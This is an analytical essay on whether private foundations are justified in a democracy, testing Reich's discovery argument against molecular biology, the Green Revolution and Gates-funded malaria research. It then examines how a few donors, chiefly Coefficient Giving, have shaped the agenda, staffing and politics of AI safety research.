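In Boston Review, Reich starts from a remark by the American judge Richard Posner, who called a perpetual charitable foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". Posner thought it resembled a hereditary monarch, except that monarchs face some political control.

In 2011, the Gates Foundation made $3.4 billion in grants, and its board consisted of Bill Gates, Melinda Gates, Bill's father and the investor Warren Buffett. American law does not require a foundation to publish a strategy, evaluate its grants or release any evaluations it carries out.

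Donors can also bind people who come after them. A later majority can repeal a bad law, but a founder can fix a foundation's purpose and leave her family to carry it out indefinitely. Taxpayers help pay for this through tax relief for charitable giving, which cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011. A legislature should therefore be able to say what the public gets in return.

Reich wants a justification for foundations that would hold even in a fairly just society. He rejects the argument that they help the poor because little of their money goes to basic needs, and because a society without desperate poverty would have no use for them if relieving poverty were their purpose.

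### The pluralism argument

Companies undersupply public goods, such as clean air and basic science, because they can't easily charge everyone who benefits. Governments can pay for them with taxes, but elected politicians tend to supply what the voter in the middle wants.

Suppose a town of 100 voters is deciding whether to fund experimental music. Sixty want to spend nothing, and each of the other 40 thinks the concerts are worth $50. The majority wins, so the town spends nothing, although the concerts are worth $2,000 in total to the people who would go. A foundation can pay for them without winning a vote. If thousands of foundations have different interests, society gets a wider range of art, research and ideas than the majority would have chosen, including some that the government dislikes.

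But the 40 music lovers get their concerts only if somebody rich shares their taste. Tenants who wanted their water tested for lead would likewise need a donor who cared about the problem. Reich concedes that foundations express the diverse preferences of the wealthy, and says he sees no way to avoid this. He then claims only that a plutocratic check on government orthodoxy may be better than no check.

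That may be true, but it is a better defence of gifts in general than of foundations, since a rich music lover could write the orchestra a cheque. Reich also doubts that pluralism requires institutions that can last forever, so he relies more on a different argument.

### The discovery argument

The discovery argument holds that foundations earn a place in a democracy by paying for long-term experiments that governments and markets avoid. It runs roughly as follows:

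1. A democracy can agree on a goal, such as better schools or lower carbon emissions, without knowing the best way to reach it.
2. Experiments can show what works, and society will always need new ones because conditions change.
3. Companies have to show quarterly results, and politicians have to show results before the next election, so neither can be relied on for slow and risky experiments.
4. Foundations have no customers or voters to satisfy, and their endowments can last indefinitely.
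5. If an experiment works, governments or companies can adopt it on a large scale. If it fails, it ends and other people learn from it.

Reich (2016), in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, justifies foundations by the same freedom that worried Posner. His examples include Andrew Carnegie's public libraries, which state and local governments came to fund, and the Ford Foundation's support for Grameen Bank, whose success led commercial banks to lend small sums to the poor. He presents the argument as a defence of one way of operating, so it does not justify foundations that operate differently.

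The third step is the weakest, because foundations are not the only institutions that can wait a long time for results. Governments pay for decades of particle physics, and drug companies often spend ten years or more on a single medicine. Public agencies seem to have more trouble backing a project that most experts expect to fail, because an official has to defend it to a committee. The real advantage of foundations may be that they need to convince so few people.

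### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky emphasized this advantage in 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and called his approach "hits-based giving". He was willing to fund projects with more than a 90% chance of failure. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because both prevent 500 deaths on average.

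Karnofsky concluded from this that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because ideas that have them usually have money already. He thought as few people as possible should make the decisions, because compromise removes the unusual ideas. He also thought staff shouldn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, or they would drift towards grants that are easy to explain. He refused to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, since the people whose advice he valued most included his friends and housemates, but he wanted staff to disclose such ties to decision-makers and look for the best counterarguments. Cari Tuna, a co-founder, told Stanford PACS that the organisation's freedom means "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet".

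This is a candid account of how discovery might work in practice, but it is hard to reconcile with public justification. Reich and Karnofsky also define success differently. For Reich, a foundation tests ways to reach goals a democracy already has, and succeeds when a government or a market takes over the result. For Karnofsky, the funder judges how much good a project does, and changing decision-makers' minds can count as a hit.

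The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* includes both a scientific success and a political one. From 2017 the organisation supported David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, and Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was also the first major funder of the campaign to relax American zoning rules, and it counts a California housing law among that campaign's wins. Any competent laboratory can check whether Baker's software works. Elected legislators passed the housing law, but Coefficient Giving had helped pay for the campaign that persuaded them, so their vote is weaker evidence that the policy is good.

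Outsiders will also struggle to tell a good hits-based funder from a lucky one. If each grant has a one in ten chance of being a hit, a funder that makes 20 grants still has a 12% chance of getting none. A much worse funder, whose grants each have a one in a hundred chance, has an 18% chance of getting at least one hit from the same number of grants. One famous success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the failures are public too. Advocates of this approach chose their favorite examples, the contraceptive pill, the polio vaccine and high-yielding crops, after learning how they turned out. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a proposal from soon after Karnofsky's essay, suggested studying how often the bets succeed. Coefficient Giving now lists some disappointments. The work it funded on genetically altering mosquitoes has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and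 most of the pandemic-preparedness funding it lobbied for never came.

### What the discovery argument asks of a foundation

A foundation that relies on the discovery argument has to meet three conditions. It must take real risks on work that governments and companies would have left undone or done much later. It must find out whether the work succeeded and let others check. When an experiment succeeds, public bodies must be free to adopt or reject it. A foundation that pays for an experiment, its evaluation and the campaign to adopt it leaves little of that decision to public bodies.

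Reich does not claim that foundations generally do this well. Molecular biology, the Green Revolution and malaria research are unusually good cases because the foundations involved had the money and staff to run serious experiments, so problems that appear in these cases are likely to be worse elsewhere.

### Molecular biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowments. Kohler (1976) explains in *The management of science* that one reason was the trustees' fear of being accused of dictating the course of science. One board spent $12.2 million on the natural sciences in the United States, only 1.1% of it specifically for research.

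Warren Weaver, who took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural-science programme in 1932, chose projects himself. A typical grant paid about $6,700 a year for three years to a team applying a tool from physics or chemistry, such as radioactive isotopes, to a biological problem. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects. If all of them received typical grants, they cost about $260,000 a year in total. The historian Lily Kay later estimated that the programme spent about $25 million in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

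*Turning Risk Appetite into Impact*, an essay for today's donors, says that almost no large philanthropy would consider such a bet now, because the field had no name and Weaver had little to show for it in the early years. The field was risky, but the scientists were a safe choice, since Weaver's early grants supported Niels Bohr, August Krogh and The Svedberg, who had all already won Nobel Prizes.

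The trustees were still nervous. It was the Depression, and one of them, Ernest Hopkins, thought much of the money should go to studying crime instead, because civilisation might not last long enough to enjoy the results of research. In 1934 the foundation reviewed all its programmes and asked outside scientists to assess Weaver's. Simon Flexner, who led the panel and ran the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, said he would not have approved the programme as a whole. He thought grants would tempt scientists away from their own interests, and he found it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate biological research. David Edsall, a trustee and dean of Harvard's medical school, expected no quick results but profound ones within a few decades.

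Edsall's forecast was good, but the review was only a partly independent evaluation. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee in charge of it, had designed the policy under review, and he wrote that he got very little from the scientists' reports. After the review, Weaver had more control over grants.

Historians disagree about what the money achieved. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, published by an association of donors, credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly". Kohler found nothing novel in Weaver's idea, because geneticists, embryologists and students of hormones were already calling for more chemistry and physics in biology. In his view, Weaver's innovation was managing a whole area of science from a foundation's office. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that Weaver's policy mainly brought the instruments and prestige of physics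 into biology, and that histories centred on the foundation give it too much credit for later discoveries. Kay argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation strongly influenced biology, steering it towards molecules together with the laboratories it favoured, such as Caltech, partly in the hope of controlling human behaviour.

Kohler's evidence suggests that Weaver redirected a field rather than created one. The idea and the scientists were already there, and he paid people to work in a particular way. Fosdick admitted in his own report that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop an enthusiasm for it. Lists of prizewinners leave out what the redirection displaced. The foundation dropped earth science, ended the research grants that universities could spend as they liked, and stopped funding scientifically weaker institutions.

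The American government probably would not have done the same in the 1930s, because it paid for its own research and hardly supported academic science. But a state could have done it, since Walter Fletcher was managing research in much the same way at Britain's Medical Research Council, a public body.

Only a small circle of trustees, officers and scientists had a say. In a 1934 report, Weaver asked whether genetics might become good enough to "breed, in the future, superior men". He may have been trying to impress his trustees, and his later programme moved away from such promises. But American states were then sterilising people they judged unfit, and those people had more reason than anyone to ask where the research might lead.

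The handover went well. By the 1950s, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale. Weaver planned the foundation's exit, which it completed in 1951. The public agencies that took over relied on peer review, so no single official had as much discretion as Weaver had.

### The Green Revolution

Weaver wanted the foundation to turn to agriculture, where it already had a promising programme. It had been paying for wheat research in Mexico since the 1940s, and in 1960 it and the Ford Foundation helped set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. Breeders in Mexico and the Philippines produced short, stiff-stemmed plants that put more of their energy into grain and did not topple when farmers used a lot of fertiliser. In 1963 Norman Borlaug, who led the wheat work, took seeds to India. By 1970 farmers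 in South Asia had planted the new wheat on nearly 10 million hectares.

The effect of this on incomes is hard to measure because countries that adopted the seeds were changing in many other ways. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) addresses the problem in two steps, first comparing crops within the same country and year, across 90 developing countries. If rice yields rose after researchers released improved rice, but yields of crops that did not yet have improved varieties did not rise, the cause was probably not weather or good government, since either would have affected the other crops too.

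Gollin and colleagues then worked out how much each country stood to gain from the new seeds, based on the crops it was growing before they arrived. If better seeds raise rice yields by 60% and cassava yields by 10%, for example, a country whose harvest was 80% rice and 20% cassava could expect a gain of 50%, while one with the opposite mix could expect 20%. They tested whether countries with larger expected gains went on to grow richer.

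"Two Blades of Grass" estimates that the Green Revolution's new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have lowered income per person in the developing world by 17% in 2010 and cost about $83 trillion in total by then. Without the Green Revolution, income per person there might be only half what it is, though the paper describes this figure as very uncertain.

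The second step is less secure than the first because it compares whole countries. Many rice-growing countries are in Asia, where economies also grew quickly for other reasons. Gollin and colleagues describe their results as robust, but while working on early drafts, Gollin served on a panel that assessed the impact of the research network behind many of these crops.

There is less evidence on deaths. In a 2018 version of the study, which covered 84 countries, Gollin and colleagues found that adopting the new varieties reduced both mortality and fertility. They estimate that a ten-year delay would have left 223 million more people in the developing world, which implies that births fell by more than deaths. Coefficient Giving repeats the popular claim that the Green Revolution saved about a billion people from starvation, but the study neither supports nor disproves that figure.

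Governments might well have produced the Green Revolution without the foundations, but later. The United States feared rural revolutions in Asia, so it had its own reasons to support crop-breeding research. But around 1960, India's whole national rice programme was making only a few dozen crosses between varieties each year, while the new rice institute averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. The estimated loss from a ten-year delay is therefore a better guide to the foundations' contribution than the estimated loss from having no Green Revolution at all. If the losses are roughly proportional to the delay, even a one-year head start was worth about $8 trillion.

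The gains were very uneven. Sorghum, millet and barley saw few improved varieties until the 1980s, and most root crops saw few until even later. One reason was that scientists in rich countries had already spent decades working on wheat, rice and maize. For today's least developed countries, the estimated cost of a ten-year delay is $392 per person, compared with $1,273 across the whole sample, though they also had less income to lose. National averages can also hide losers within a country. A farmer without irrigation or fertiliser might have gained little from the seeds while his neighbours' larger harvests pushed down the price of his crop.

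Farmers had more choice than pupils who have to follow a donor's curriculum. Nobody owned the new varieties, farmers could save and share the seeds, and anyone could refuse them. But families who lived on cassava had no say in whether rice came first, and could reasonably have complained if breeders had stopped at rice and wheat. The foundations could have answered that these crops offered the quickest gains for the largest number of hungry people and that others would follow. A cassava farmer could accept that reason, particularly since two new centres took on additional crops in 1967, but there is no sign that anyone was obliged to give it to him.

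Public bodies then took over most of the work. National programmes released the seeds and adapted them to local conditions, and aid agencies joined the foundations in funding the international centres. The centres now number 15 and have a combined budget of nearly $1 billion a year. Much of this public money comes from governments that are not accountable to the farmers.

### Malaria research and the Kochi memo

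When the Gates Foundation began funding malaria research, a public body, the World Health Organization (WHO), already recommended treatments and judged the evidence for them, but it paid for little research. In the late 1990s the world was spending as little as $84 million a year on malaria research, and most drug companies had left the field. Between 2000 and early 2008 the Gates Foundation put in $1.2 billion, or roughly $150 million a year. Malaria fit the foundation's stated focus. *Strategy Overview Malaria* (2011) says that the foundation concentrates on problems of the poor that get too little attention and funding.

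In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the WHO, sent his director-general a memo about the Gates Foundation's dominance. McNeil (2008) made it public the following February in a New York Times report, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*. Kochi called the foundation's money crucial. But he wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'", because their funding was tied to that of others in the group and each had an interest in protecting the others' work. He said independent reviewers were becoming hard to find, and he described the foundation's decision-making as closed and accountable only to itself.

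Kochi's main example was IPTi, a treatment in which babies receive an older malaria drug at their vaccination visits. In early studies, it cut malaria cases by about 25%. WHO scientists had doubts because each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions, and the parasite was becoming resistant to it. Kochi wrote that when his agency hesitated to recommend the treatment, the foundation and the scientists it paid responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

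Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's health programme, replied that the foundation encouraged outside review and did not hold scientists captive. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo was one department's view and that the committees which set WHO policy included scientists without Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health-policy specialist at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right", but he blamed the foundation's malaria chief personally.

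Kochi was a flawed witness. He had lost an earlier post partly because he offended donors. GiveWell's *Malaria "success story" questioned* (2009) relayed a complaint that he had rushed to the press a dubious report of 50% to 60% falls in child deaths in three African countries. McNeil's report also names no scientist who lost a grant for disagreeing. Still, he was describing the ordinary consequences of having one dominant funder, which can occur without anyone at the foundation making threats.

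The WHO recommended IPTi in 2010 for places where resistance to the drug was still limited. The foundation's scientists may have been right about the treatment, or their pressure may have worked. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and that is the most serious part of Kochi's complaint. A public body's recommendation is a weaker check when one donor has paid for the trials and many of the available reviewers, and is also pressing for a particular answer.

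The foundation influenced the choice of goals too. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. Research priorities then shifted towards a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*. That vaccine would benefit other people, but a child who received it could still catch malaria. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reports that Kochi preferred to spend the money on mosquito nets. His director-general, Margaret Chan, publicly backed eradication in a speech, according to a news report reposted by IDDO, an infectious-disease data group.

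Some of the Gates Foundation's long-term bets succeeded. In 2008 few experts expected a malaria vaccine soon, but in 2021 the WHO recommended RTS,S, which the drug company GSK had developed partly with the foundation's money. The vaccine protects the children who receive it.

People who lived with malaria had little say in any of this, except through their governments' votes at the WHO. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) examined 1,094 of the foundation's health grants, worth $8.95 billion, and found that 20 organisations shared 65% of the money. The Lancet's *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009) praised the foundation for bringing new energy and money to the field. But according to Global Health Watch, a critical report, the journal's editors also thought that the grants did not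 match the diseases of the very poorest. The report adds that most of the money went to organisations in rich countries.

Scientists who had received large malaria grants replied in *The Lancet*, in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, that this kind of count misses money that the first recipient passes on to partners in developing countries. Although hardly neutral, they were right that a grant to a university in Seattle may pay for a clinic in Tanzania, but the university still decides which clinic.

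The foundation moved in the opposite direction from the one Reich describes when it gave $105 million to create the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. The institute would judge treatments and rank countries' health systems, which were core tasks of the WHO. Its director, Christopher Murray, had worked at the WHO and said that the world needed an independent source because member states put pressure on the organization. That is a good reason to have a second set of figures, since each set can expose errors in the other, but not to let a privately funded institute replace the WHO, whose members can at least vote on how it is run.

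### Are foundations too cautious?

These cases make foundations look better than they usually are. Reich himself cites Waldemar Nielsen, who wrote several books about foundations and thought they were more often on the "trailing edge" of change than the cutting edge. Many are also too small to discover much. The number of American foundations with less than $1 million in assets nearly doubled between 1993 and 2010. Foundations this small rarely have paid staff and almost never give away more than $50,000 a year.

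Reich replies that he is setting a standard, and that if foundations fall short of it, the failure counts against them. He suggests that the law might require foundations to have a minimum of perhaps $10 million or $50 million in assets. But the discovery argument then best defends the largest foundations, whose power is hardest to reconcile with political equality. It doesn't help to justify a small family foundation that pays for a choir, though a foundation with so little power hardly needs justifying.

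Foundations may also be cautious partly in response to criticism, as the Rockefeller boards were in the 1920s. Trustees who expect to defend every grant in public will probably choose fewer strange ones. But strange grants are sometimes the valuable ones. This may have been true of grants for research that few voters or customers were asking for, which for many years included AI safety. Publishing results after a grant ends should do less damage than requiring approval beforehand, because it doesn't let anyone block an odd idea before it is tried.

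Large foundations do sometimes stop funding projects that fail. According to KFF, when Bill Gates reviewed a set of research projects in 2010, he said the Gates Foundation had dropped some because they weren't working and others because someone had found a better way. But the foundation was evaluating its own projects, and it had changed the goals of some.

### Who bears the cost of a failed experiment?

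Reich says that failed experiments end and that society has presumably learned something. He gives too little attention to the people in them. Suppose a foundation tries a different teaching method in each of ten schools, with 500 pupils per school. Nine methods fail and cost each pupil a month of learning, while the tenth works and gains each pupil six months. Overall, the pupils lose 4,500 months and gain 3,000, so every child who entered the trial could expect to lose by it. But if the state then uses the successful method to teach 100,000 children, they gain 600,000 months. Society should therefore want somebody to run the trial, even though each parent has good reason to keep her own child out of it.

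Governments experiment on people too, often with less care. A school board that introduces a bad curriculum harms pupils who never agreed to it. But parents can vote against the board, a remedy they don't have when a foundation loses interest and leaves.

Consent solves much of the problem where people can give it. Parents can refuse to enter a baby in a drug trial, and an Indian farmer could plant the new wheat in one field and keep his old seeds in another. Individual consent does not work for a school district's only high school, or for altered mosquitoes that cross from one village to the next. In those cases, a public body that answers to the people affected should decide whether the experiment goes ahead, because a handover afterward comes too late. Foundations would lose some of the freedom that Reich values, and officials would sometimes block a good idea. But foundations could still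 fund laboratory work, crop breeding and voluntary trials without this approval, and two of the best-known successes, molecular biology and the Green Revolution, came mostly from work of that kind.

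## How have donors shaped AI safety research?

AI safety research consists mostly of running experiments on AI models and publishing the results, so donors rarely need anyone's permission to fund it. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave the institute $1 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and their grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety research the same year. Donors gave much more to computing in general. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) lists, among other gifts, $350 million from the investor Stephen Schwarzman in 2018 for a college of computing at MIT.

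AI safety now has a much larger budget, and Moskovitz and Tuna still supplied most of the charitable part of it in 2025.

### Who pays for it now

Manifund runs a website where researchers publicly post funding proposals. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, adds up published grants where possible and estimates the rest from announcements, job advertisements and private messages.

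| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | A staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate from general announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page that no longer exists |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | Its upper limit for all causes |
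| Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish pooled fund | No figure | $100 million | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund | None | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

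Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million, or 72%, of the 2025 total. Manifund calculated that amount by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophes in general. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI programme gives a figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which would make the share 69%. About a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025 came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If the same was true of AI, the couple still supplied more than half of the field's charitable money.

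Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 54% using the 2026 column, but that column mixes actual grants with targets. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but had not published a list of them by November.

The funders are also connected. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the fund's $34 million went to AI that year, based on a reading of the 89 grantees' websites. In the fund's main 2026 round, Tallinn put up $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Both men also backed Lightcone Commons.

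This makes it harder for a grantee to find independent funding. The laboratory FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. Having five funders protects a laboratory better than having one, but the protection is weaker when some of them are connected.

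Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so no comparable total exists for them. Governments mostly spend little. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average budget of the new government AI safety institutes at $10 million. At that average, the eleven members of the institutes' international network would have $110 million in total. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, although some of that will pay for several years of work.

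### Choosing the problems

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving published a list of technical research topics it wanted to fund and invited proposals. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that this helped raise its technical safety spending from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Researchers without other funding had good reason to choose a topic from the list, which is consistent with Raymond Fosdick's remark about foundations and astronomy.

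Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for people to found new safety organisations. It lists projects the funder wants someone to start and offers grants of $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Because it supplies about 70% of the charitable money for AI safety, its list comes close to being the field's agenda, so its choices are more open to objection than a small donor's would be.

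Berger warns his staff against the "strategic funder" trap of thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. But Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions and involved fewer people in them. A typical AI grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

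Fast grantmaking can be valuable if dangerous systems arrive soon, but it makes disclosure afterwards more important. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Manifund could not find the grant in Coefficient Giving's public database in November. Outsiders who relied on the database would have badly underestimated the funder's influence, even though Coefficient Giving hadn't hidden the grant.

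### Training and placing people

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by people connected with a Stanford student group. The project became MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4% to 7% of applicants. MATS says, according to Berger, that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger also says these alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes.

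Those numbers don't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. People who win a place on such a selective programme are already talented and interested. Still, MATS probably has a longer-lasting influence on what the field studies than a research grant does, because its alumni go on to choose their own projects and hire other people.

Donor funding has also kept the field's professional network small. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. Such connections are common in a young field, but they leave fewer people who can judge a grant without knowing the recipient.

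### Policy staff and think tanks

Open Philanthropy committed $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown. The center advises American officials on AI and other subjects, and it later helped to fund FAR.AI. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to spend a year or two in government. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon fellows were working on AI in federal agencies and the offices of influential senators.

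The critics Bordelon cited feared that the programme would turn Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. Horizon denied that it pushed fellows towards any agenda. Outside organisations have long paid for scientific fellows in Congress, and senators could ignore the fellows' advice. But congressional offices have few technical staff, so a donor who supplies them affects which problems a senator hears about, and people who lose benefits because of a faulty algorithm usually can't afford to do the same.

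Open Philanthropy's influence is easiest to see in who was available to brief members of Congress. Neither the fellows' presence nor a new law proves that it changed the outcome, because members had other reasons to worry about AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board, with a role in overseeing safety and governance. In its public explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work the money would pay for.

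Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was equal to about 22% of the roughly $137 million that, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI received in donations in its first four years. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Readers who knew of these ties could give less weight to Open Philanthropy's judgement, but nobody outside the organisation could overrule it.

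Boards deliberate in private, so it is hard to tell what the seat achieved. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was a director. He left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at the Georgetown centre, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but employees and investors revolted and he returned within five days. Toner then left the board.

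A donor could reasonably want someone concerned with safety on such a board. But the grant also helped a laboratory that went on to accelerate the commercial race in AI. Because Open Philanthropy was paying for influence over decisions that would affect many people, it owed the public more explanation than for an ordinary research grant, including some account of how the director used the seat.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

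In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the FTX Future Fund, which started in February with the hope of giving away up to $1 billion that year. By the end of June its staff had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments, covering AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns.

In November FTX ran out of money to return its customers' deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

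Some grantees had hired people or turned down other work because they expected the money. Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because the bankruptcy estate could try to recover it for FTX's creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist projects, later agreed to pay back about $27 million, all the money it had received from FTX in 2022.

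Open Philanthropy offered to consider applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse, but paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out what it could afford. Researchers who had briefly had two large funders therefore became more dependent on the one that was left. They had no say in how FTX ran its business and little way of knowing that the money came from fraud.

A similar shock could happen without any fraud. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and AI company employees obviously do. One commenter thought that safety funding would then matter less, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Even if funding mattered less to the field's goals,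 a laboratory would still have to pay its staff.

### Did the money change questions or conclusions?

Coefficient Giving's spending is good evidence that money changed which questions people studied. Its spending on technical safety more than tripled after it published a list of topics, and Berger credits the list with part of the increase. It is much harder to show that money changed researchers' conclusions. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled studies of drugs and devices and found that company-sponsored ones reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest. There is no comparable study of donors in AI safety.

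In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors come closest to describing how money and belief interact. They argue that four parts of the field reinforce each other: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A newcomer might come across the idea of existential risk on a forum, get career advice from people who take it seriously, win a prize for an essay about it, and find a job at a donor-funded organization. Members of the community then carry its assumptions into companies, universities and government.

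This is a plausible account of how a donor can help a belief spread without asking anyone to hold it. But the study is qualitative and has no comparison group, so it can't show that the same people would have reached other conclusions without the money.

Donors can also change the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that half of 100 researchers think AI could cause human extinction, and a donor then pays for 40 more who already think so. The share rises from 50% to 64%, and a survey would seem to show that experts have become more worried. Coefficient Giving can have this effect just by hiring and training people who find the problems it works on important, as almost any funder would, even if it never punishes dissent.

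*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often AI safety researchers write papers with researchers in AI ethics, a field that concentrates on fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, a higher share than chance would produce. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

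The gap is real, but the headline figure probably overstates it. Roytburg and Miller also report separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. For every collaboration between the two fields, these imply about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within a field. The arithmetic works only if the headline figure leaves out collaborations with researchers whose papers touched on both subjects, and those researchers made up 51% of the network.

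The study also records co-authorship but not funding. Separate funders may have widened the gap between safety and ethics researchers, but the two groups also trained in different departments and often disagree about what matters. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, although many donor-funded safety groups release their work as preprints first. A better test of donors' influence would follow researchers before and after their first large grant and compare them with similar applicants who narrowly missed one.

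The most direct testimony comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published *Democratising Risk* in 2021. Cremer wrote at the time that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared it would offend funders. She and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. They argued in the paper that the study of existential risk leaned too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which combined hopes for radically enhanced humans with a moral theory that gives enormous weight to future lives. They thought most people did not share these views, and wanted more varied methods and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

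Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker who went on to lead the FTX Future Fund, replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone in his funding decisions. Other readers objected that the paper bundled views that many researchers held separately or not at all. Beckstead's reply was generous, but a scholar deciding whether to publish would have had to trust it, and it did not bind other funders. Cremer and Kemp's account is decent evidence that some people censored themselves or tried to censor others, but not that funders retaliated or that researchers altered their findings.

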